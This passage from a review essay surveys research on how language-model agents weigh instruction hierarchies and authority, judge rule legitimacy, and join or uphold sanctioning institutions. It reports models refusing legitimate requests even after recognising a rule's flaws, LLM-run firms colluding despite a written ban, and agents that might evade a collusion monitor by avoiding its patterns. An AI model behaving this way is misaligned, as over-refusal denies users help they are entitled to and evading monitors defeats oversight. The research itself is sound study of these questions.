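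Each instruction appeared in the system message in half of the prompts. A model that ignored rank and followed its default tendencies would therefore have followed the system message in about half of the cases where it followed either instruction. Rates near 10% suggest that the weakest models usually followed the user's instruction or satisfied neither. The user's instruction also came last, next to the task, which may have made models more likely to follow it.

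Claude 3.5 Sonnet's obedience to the higher-ranking of two instructions rose from 20.3% to 76.8% when the researchers labelled the instructions and said which took precedence. It was 77.7% when the statement of precedence was in the user's message, so the wording mattered far more than the official position.

The conference version of the paper, *Control Illusion* (2026), adds that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influence models more than the system and user roles do. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) used 120,000 prompts to examine how this happens inside Llama-3.1-8B. Some prompts attributed one instruction to a chief executive and the other to an intern, while others set the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, or a large majority of professionals against a minority. For this comparison, Zeng estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the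 model's answer, rather than counting how often the model obeyed. The majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0% of prompts, whereas the system message contributed at least as much as the user's instruction in only 6.5%.

That gap is probably larger than is typical, because Llama-3.1-8B is an unusual model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between instructions, and compared how often they followed an instruction in the system message with how often they followed it when both instructions shared one channel. Gemma-4-31B followed the instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message, and two other models about 20 points more often. Two models showed no effect, and three followed it less often, with Llama-3.1-8B showing the largest drop, 29 points. Zeng's comparison also changes the position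 of the instructions along with their rank, since the chief executive's and the intern's instructions both appear inside the user's message.

Zeng's other result is less exposed to these problems. A simple statistical classifier could predict from the model's internal activity which instruction it would obey. The features that predicted this in conflicts between system and user instructions were almost unrelated to those that predicted it for executives, journals and majorities. This model, at least, does not seem to use a single internal representation of authority for both official rank and social standing.

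### Experts and people with the right to decide

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit statements of authority changed how models treated a partner more than credentials did. Credentials such as a PhD and 18 years of experience produced an asymmetry of 6%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The paper attributes the larger effect of authority to training that rewards models for following instructions. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the result as evidence of social understanding, because telling a model that its partner has authority comes close to instructing it to defer.

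*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models let a source's credibility outweigh the evidence. The researchers study it by adding hints that point to wrong answers to medical questions and varying the expertise of the person said to have given the hint.

The two papers need not conflict. Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reason to do something. A doctor's hint is evidence about a medical question, even if it turns out to be wrong, but having a PhD doesn't give someone the right to decide what a partner does. In the apple village, an agronomist might correctly tell the newcomer that bananas are worth more, but a newcomer who treated the agronomist as the chief would still get scolded.

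Models also seem to share a rough idea of who outranks whom. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) compared the rankings of social authority implied by the choices of six models: Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen, Gemini and Llama. Kendall's tau between two models averaged 0.78, which means they put roughly 89% of pairs in the same order. For rankings of who should receive medical help first, tau was only 0.48, or about 74% of pairs.

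This shared ranking could help strangers coordinate. Two newcomers from different companies might both follow whichever chief has the grander title, and so make the same choice without discussing it. But the ranking would mislead both in a village where the growers respect chief B's inherited title but plant what chief A announces. Agreement among models is therefore not evidence that they have identified the chief whom the growers follow.

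None of these experiments includes evidence that anyone has been punished. Even Zeng's majority is only a statement about what most professionals do, which doesn't show that they mind whether others do it. The debates and the café did include punishment, but no chiefs or titles. No one has tested whether a current model would follow B's title or the scoldings that back A.

### Will a model help someone break an illegitimate rule?

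An agent that has found the authoritative chief may still need to judge whether he is entitled to his authority. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested a related judgement with 1,290 requests for help in evading a rule. The rule-makers ranged from national governments to landlords and housing associations. In the control cases, the rule was just, legitimate and properly applied. In the others, there was a good reason to break it:

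- The body behind the rule had no standing, for instance because it had seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction.
- The content of the rule was indefensible.
- Officials applied a sound rule unfairly, for instance retroactively.
- The rule was valid, but the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

A language model wrote the requests, automated checks screened them, and two human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 200. The researchers gave the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, all of which have since had successors. Another model judged whether each answer gave advice the user could act on, and these judgments closely matched those of human reviewers.

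The models helped with 4.2% of the control requests and 24.6% of the others. They helped most often, in 32.9% of cases, when the rule came from an illegitimate authority. So they treat illegitimate rules differently from legitimate ones, and "blind" is too strong a word for the average model. But they still declined about two-thirds of the requests to get around an illegitimate authority.

Dangerous information explains only part of this caution. After excluding requests that might require knowledge of subjects such as weapons or fraud, Pattison and colleagues found that models still declined 59.6% of the requests that had a good reason behind them. The models often refused even when they recognised the problem with the rule. They discussed it in 57.5% of the cases where there was one, and in more than half of their refusals. The true rates of discussion are probably somewhat lower, because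 human reviewers found that the judge too readily credited models with discussing the problem.

Some refusals may be more reasonable than they look, because the model hears only from the person who wants to break the rule. A tenant who writes that the housing association exceeded its powers may be right, or may have left out the meeting at which the residents voted for the rule. The automated checks required each story to settle the matter for a careful reader, but a story can do so only if the reader believes it. A model that demanded independent evidence before helping would count as refusing, even if it reasoned well about legitimacy. Adding a court ruling or the association's charter to the same requests would show how much of the refusal comes from doubt about the facts.

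Individual models differed widely. The GPT-5.4 configurations helped with at most 10.8% of the requests with a good reason behind them, and the full-size model helped no more often when it reasoned at length first. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of these requests, but also with 33.5% of the control requests. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 is more permissive and no more discriminating. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The gap between Grok 4's two rates is 24.5 percentage points, larger than the average of about 20, but it was less than twice as likely to help with a request that had a good reason as with a control request, while the average model was almost six times as likely.

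Lazar, one of the three researchers, argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, that training models to obey their own rules also makes them zealous about getting users to obey theirs. The experiment can't confirm this, because it did not compare models with and without that training. Lazar also uses "normative competence" more broadly, to mean the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. A model could predict every sanction in a village and still lack competence in that sense if it did not assess whether the rule deserved support.

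Declining to advise a rule-breaker is also much milder than punishing one, so these results don't show that the same models would report a neighbour to an unjust regime.

### What does someone like me do here?

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* offers one possible explanation of why a model would discuss what is wrong with a rule and then refuse anyway. The theory is about people, and it models them as if each had a language model in their head. On this account, people usually act by completing a familiar pattern. They ask what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation. A rational calculator would instead list the options, predict the consequences of each and choose the one with the highest expected value.

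In the theory's main example, Alice is hungry, sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden should have a stronger effect and come to mind in many more situations. The example involves no penalty. A chief's announcement could work the same way, as a line of context that makes some actions more likely than others.

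In this theory, sanctions are also part of the context, so gossip about a grower can change Tom's idea of what a decent grower does, even if the grower never hears it.

In the village where bananas bring 12 and apples bring 10, five critics each take away 1 from a newcomer they see picking bananas. If the newcomer calculates expected sanctions and thinks the critics will see its choice with probability q, bananas are worth 12 − 5q on average. It should pick apples when q is above 0.4 and bananas when q is below 0.4. An agent that instead asks what a guest does might pick apples even when q is 0.1. The same agent might pick bananas when q is 0.9 if its instructions describe it as a rival trader.

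The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and must recall, from implicit ones, which they have absorbed through repetition. In a language model, the explicit norms would be in the prompt and the implicit ones in the trained network. When the two conflict, the implicit norm usually prevails, and argument does little to change it. This fits the refusals well. A model may have a trained habit of declining to help people break rules, and its own reasoning about a particular rule may not overcome that habit. It also fits Geng and colleagues' finding that every model preferred lowercase text to capitals. The improvement from labelling instructions shows that a clear enough explicit norm can still override an implicit one.

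GPT-4's obedience to Skymeadow's lone chieftain also fits this account. The café experiment fits less well. The theory's conjecture is that newcomers adopt a group's norms by observing sanctions, but the models in the experiment learned much more from their own penalties than from anyone else's.

The theory is also hard to refute. According to the theory, pattern completion can account for any effect that other theories explain by incentives, and calculating expected value is a habit that some cultures teach. A newcomer that switched crops at exactly q = 0.4 would fit both this theory and one based on incentives. An experimenter could learn more by stating the payoffs and the chance of punishment, holding them fixed, and changing only the newcomer's role from guest to trader. If the newcomer's choice changed, expected sanctions could not fully explain it.

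The theory is also limited by how it defines a norm. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), calls behaviour normative when it is suggested by a pattern of sanctioning that is conventional across much of society. Read strictly, this excludes the rule of a five-grower village, although the same mechanism should work there. Like sanction regret, the definition also accepts the community's standard whether or not it is right.

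### Checking authority instead of guessing it

If models are unreliable judges of authority, designers could give them something to check. The essay on AI agents and democracy that defined sanction regret proposes several digital classification institutions for this purpose. They could help the retailer's agent that a local elected official messaged, urging it to drop a supplier.

Suppose an elected local official asks a retailer to drop a supplier. The message has the right form, since it comes from someone with a title and a public office. The social evidence may also look convincing if other retailers have already dropped the supplier, but they may have done so because they fear the official. The request is weak on procedure, because winning a local election doesn't by itself entitle anyone to choose a private company's suppliers.

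A *certificate authority* is a trusted organisation that vouches for identities online, for example by confirming that a website belongs to the bank it claims to represent. It can revoke a certificate if the holder breaches the authority's standards. The essay suggests extending such certificates to the abilities and conduct of AI agents, with a check that the agent now running is the one that earned the certificate. In the supplier case, a certificate could prove that the message came from the official, but not that the official had the authority to send it. An agent that treated a verified identity as proof of a valid order could do more harm than one that was unsure who sent the message.

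A *reputation network* collects ratings from past dealings, as online marketplaces do. The agent could use it to check whether the supplier delivers on time or breaks contracts. But if customers marked the supplier down for its politics, the rating would only reflect the boycott the agent was trying to evaluate.

*Model Specification Institutions* would rule directly on agents' conduct. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or digital juries would write and maintain a document of standards, and the institution would publish worked examples and answer agents' questions. A retailers' trade association could create such an institution to commit its members' agents to resisting political pressure, and retailers could decide whether to join. The essay gives three versions of the official's complaint, each of which needs a different kind of help.

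| The official's complaint | What the agent has to find out | Where it could look |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier opposed the official's re-election | Whether political pressure is an acceptable reason | The association's document, which rules it out |
| The supplier used unfair labour practices | Whether a court or regulator has found this, and whether the law is in dispute | A public service that confirms valid court orders |
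| The supplier insulted a wealthy resident | Whether a civility norm applies to everyone, or the official is doing a rich friend a favour | Worked examples, or a jury if none fits |

These institutions are mostly proposals, but a narrow version already exists. Organisations that fight child abuse keep shared lists of digital fingerprints of illegal images, and platforms check uploads against these lists and remove any matches. The organisations classify and the platforms act, much as a chief announces and the growers criticise. Few people dispute what belongs on these lists, but the supplier's case is difficult because people disagree.

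### Who authorises the registry?

A certificate is only as trustworthy as its issuer, which may hold a certificate from a larger issuer. On the web, this chain ends with a small number of organisations that browser and operating system makers have decided to trust. The essay argues that Model Specification Institutions need a better basis for trust than a company's decision, and that their members should be chosen through democratically determined procedures, much as courts select juries, rather than by AI developers.

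Somebody still has to recognise the procedure. Hart ended a similar regress by grounding his rule of recognition in a fact about how officials behave, and a registry for AI agents would need the same kind of support. The newcomer would no longer have to judge every message from every official, but it would have to find out which registry the other agents and their owners consult, which is the same problem as with chiefs A and B.

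Now suppose the trade association tells its members to ignore the official, while a registry run by the city lists the supplier as one to avoid. The agent should first check what each body has the authority to decide. If a statute tells retailers not to buy from firms with unpaid wage judgments, and a court has issued such a judgment, the city's listing prevails on that point, but the statute gives the city no power to punish the supplier for opposing someone's re-election. The essay relies on constitutions and similar institutions to draw such boundaries, but does not say what an agent should do when two bodies claim authority over the same question and nothing ranks them. Both may hold valid certificates. A cautious agent could honour its existing orders, place no new ones for a few days, and ask the retailer to decide.

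Giving one registry the final word would remove the disagreement, but every agent would then share the registry's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 retailers' agents independently judge an innocent supplier, each with a 5% chance of getting it wrong. The supplier loses about 50 customers. If all the agents instead consult a single registry that errs in 1% of cases, the average loss falls to 10 customers, but when the registry errs, the supplier loses all 1,000. The supplier would then need a quick way to appeal to a body that the agents already ranked above the registry.

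## Do language-model agents choose and uphold sanctioning institutions themselves?

A registry of suppliers has no effect unless the retailers' agents consult it and stop buying from the firms it blacklists. Chief A depends on the growers in the same way. An agent could recognise such an institution and still refuse to join it, or join but leave the punishing to others.

### People who could change groups

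In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in *Science* that let people choose between a group with punishment and one without. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes it in detail. The 84 participants played anonymously for 30 rounds, in populations of twelve. Each round, they chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

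Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the punishing group could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member, or pay 1 to give another member 1. Members of the other group could only keep their tokens. Each player earns 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

Only 31 people chose the punishing group in the first round. They earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the other group, because they punished free-riders so heavily. Just 11 of the 31 both contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to punish. But from the fifth round onwards, high contributors in the punishing group earned more than free-riders outside it, and people began to move into it. In the last round, 92.9% chose the punishing group. Over the whole game, its members contributed 18.3 tokens on average, compared with 2.9 in the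 other group.

Of the people who switched to the punishing group, 62.9% started punishing immediately, although they would have earned more by contributing and leaving the punishment to others. Punishing cost them less as cooperation spread and left fewer free-riders to punish. Towards the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who didn't.

In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Henrich (2006) treats the experiment as a study of equilibrium selection. People can copy successful members of other groups or move to those groups, and either can spread the more cooperative equilibrium.

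Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9% of participants chose the punishing group in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than other participants. More than half of the participants in every laboratory joined the punishing group in the first round, so the reluctance to join early in the original experiment may have been peculiar to its participants. The eventual preference for the punishing group is better established, at least in Europe.

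### The same choice for language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents almost the same game. Seven agents played for 15 rounds, with the same endowments, multiplier and prices for punishing and rewarding. They could not talk, but each saw its own last five rounds and anonymous records of what the others had done. The prompt explained both groups and labelled them "Sanctioning Institution" and "Sanction-Free Institution", so the agents had to choose an institution but did not have to recognise which one allowed sanctions.

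Deterrence takes a joint effort, as with the pond thief. When all seven agents are in the punishing group, an agent gains about 15.4 by keeping its 20 tokens, so the other six have to spend at least six punishment tokens between them to deter it.

The table gives averages over all rounds. The last five rows show reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

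| Model | Tokens contributed | Chose the punishing group | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
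| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. The o1-mini agents increasingly left the punishing group, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. In one explanation, an o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff in a group that could not enforce cooperation.

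Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring cooperation. Their results support this, but are weaker evidence that reasoning makes models selfish, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the conventional ones in more than their reasoning. The three versions of o3-mini are a closer comparison because they differ only in reasoning effort. Contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, although the highest setting had only one run.

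Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the models' shares for the whole game with a human figure of 92.9% from the last round, which hides a difference in how people and models came to choose the punishing group. Most people in the original experiment avoided that group until they had seen that it was profitable. Llama's agents hardly needed such experience, choosing the group in all but 2 of 525 decisions.

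Llama may have worked out the advantages from the rules. Its training data may also have included the original experiment, since the prompt used that experiment's names for the groups. Llama's and o1-mini's behaviour stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the game's numbers or presented it as a story. This makes it less likely that the exact wording explains the result, but a model could still recognise a famous experiment by its structure.

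### Joining without punishing

GPT-4o's agents nearly always joined the punishing group but did little to uphold its institution. They punished almost nobody, even though nearly half of their contributions were below 15 tokens. Every model in the study gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward.

Rewards are a poor substitute for punishment in this game. A reward moves one token from one member to another, so it leaves the group no richer, and members have to keep giving tokens to sustain cooperation. A believable threat of punishment uses no tokens while everybody contributes. In a later experiment, Gürerk offered people a group whose members could reward but not punish. Cooperation started fairly high and then deteriorated. A group that could only punish did as well as the original group, which could do both.

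The agents that mostly rewarded one another kept up their contributions for 15 rounds. But none of the conventional models produced free-riders, which the study defines as agents that contribute 5 tokens or fewer. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-4o or Llama would pay to punish a persistent free-rider, or keep rewarding the other agents while the free-rider took advantage of them.

Punishment can also leave a group worse off. The o3-mini agents at the highest setting earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. With average contributions of 12.6, they should have earned about 47.5 before any sanctions. Rewards cancel out across the group, so punishments must have caused the loss of about 10.5 tokens. The human punishing groups also lost money at first, but they recovered as contributions rose. With only one run of 15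 rounds, we can't tell whether the o3-mini agents would have recovered too.

### Newer models and a mediator

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on four games, including a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. It compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile: playing repeatedly with the same partner, playing with new partners who can see one's record, signing contracts for side payments, and delegating the decision to a mediator. It did not repeat the choice between a group that punishes and one that doesn't.

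When the agents played the games once without any of these mechanisms, all six models defected throughout, with or without reasoning. This doesn't settle whether the gap in *Corrupted by Reasoning* still exists, because an agent that plays only once has no future payoffs to consider. Tewolde and colleagues also gave their agents selfish goals, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoided suggesting any goal.

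A mediator makes moves on behalf of the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Tom delegates, Ruth gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting on her own, because the mediator then defects for Tom. If Tom doesn't delegate, Ruth does as well by delegating as by defecting.

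Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. Cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when agents kept changing partners. In theory, all four mechanisms allow a cooperative equilibrium, so theory alone could not have predicted this ranking. The agents still had to reach that equilibrium, and some mechanisms made this much easier than others.

The agents usually gave their own payoffs as at least part of the reason for their decisions. Self-interest had led o1-mini to stop contributing, but it can be a reason to cooperate when there is a mediator. The mediator also removes the need for volunteers to carry out punishment, because it automatically withholds cooperation from anyone who stays out.

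Agents in this experiment had only one mediator, so they did not have to find out whom the others trusted, as they would with two. If Ruth delegated to one mediator and Tom to the other, each mediator would be acting for only one player and would defect. Ruth and Tom would get 1 each even though both had tried to cooperate, much like two growers who follow different chiefs.

### Rules that agents make for themselves

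Groups can also write their own rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources and identified eight principles behind their success. According to *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026), the principles include letting the people affected by the rules set them, monitoring how members use the resource, and matching the severity of sanctions to the offence.

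*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) studies language-model agents that harvest from a common resource. The agents can monitor and punish one another, and adopt the strategies and beliefs of more successful agents. The simulation gives them no explicit rewards, so they can't calculate the advantage of free-riding from a formula, as o1-mini could. They have to learn from what happens after they harvest, monitor or punish. The models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation and formed norms.

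This design is closer to how a village might develop its own rules. It tests whether agents can build and enforce an order together, not whether a newcomer can identify an existing institution. A model could do well at one and badly at the other. For example, five agents might agree on a sensible fishing limit, but one of them might still follow the wrong chief after moving to another village.

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, had already shown that agents could write rules and spread them without any institution. Using a design they call CRSEC, they placed language-model agents in a simulated town, Smallville, and made a few of them "norm entrepreneurs", who try to persuade others to adopt their standards. A language model wrote each entrepreneur's standards to suit that agent's character. The other agents picked up rules from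 conversations and from watching behaviour, checked them against their existing rules, and used the ones they accepted when planning their day.

In every run, all the agents came to accept and follow some shared standards, and conflicts almost disappeared. One agent, a habitual smoker, gradually accepted a rule against smoking indoors and later reminded another agent who broke it, which is a mild form of third-party punishment.

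Much of this enforcement came from the experiment's design. The program asked each agent to look for behaviour that conflicted with its standards and then decide whether to speak up, and the entrepreneurs always did. The experiment therefore shows that agents can enforce standards when a program leads them through the steps, but not that they would do so unprompted, or that they would pay for it as members of the human punishing group did.

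### A ban with and without enforcement

If agents can't be relied on to punish one another, designers can give the job to a separate system. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Institutional AI* because they doubt that training and written instructions can hold capable agents to a rule once breaking it would serve their goals. They propose a *governance graph*, a formal scheme that defines who may act, what others can observe, which acts bring penalties and how to review the evidence.

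Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms run by language models repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. Making more of a product lowered its price, so the firms could earn more, and customers would pay more, if each firm concentrated on one product and left the other to its rival. The firms couldn't message each other, but they saw each other's past output and could still divide the market.

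The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three regimes:

- The firms had no rules against collusion.
- The prompt contained a written ban on collusion, and nobody enforced it.
- A program checked public market data for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and in some cases suspended a firm from the market. Both firms received a notice every round about their standing and how to restore it.

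| Regime | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, but its effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Some of this may be chance, since each figure comes from 15 runs. Monitoring and penalties reduced the score in all six pairings.

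Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain deterrence with the condition

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from one round of collusion. If colluding brings in an extra $300 and leads to a penalty 60% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $500. But this compares a penalty with the profit from a single round. A firm that colludes for five rounds before facing a penalty has already gained $1,500, and by the same reasoning the penalty would have to be $2,500. The delay matters in practice, because the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average.

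The experiment is good evidence that agents may ignore an announced rule when they profit from breaking it and nobody enforces it. It is less clear which part of the enforced regime made the difference. The firms faced fines, but they also received regular notices about their standing and how to recover it, while the written ban never changed. The researchers had also tested several versions of the penalty system and chosen one that worked well. Sending the same notices without the fines would help show how much the fines mattered.

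The score also measures much the same patterns that the monitoring program looks for, namely how far the firms specialise and how far each dominates a product. Firms could therefore have lowered their score by learning to avoid these patterns while finding another way to keep prices high. Their combined profit did fall, from about 79,800 without rules to 66,800 with enforcement, but the fines account for part of that drop.

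This experiment tests whether agents comply with an enforced rule, which is much easier than upholding one. The prompt stated which rules applied, and programs issued all 303 warnings and 427 fines. None of the agents chose the institution, recognised it from others' behaviour or punished anyone on its behalf.

An institution that only classified acts would probably have failed in this market even if the agents had been perfectly competent. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model join a boycott because they want the seller to stop cheating them. Here, both firms gain from dividing the market, so neither has a reason to punish the other for breaking the ban. Such an institution would need the support of the customers, who lose from the division but are not players in the game.
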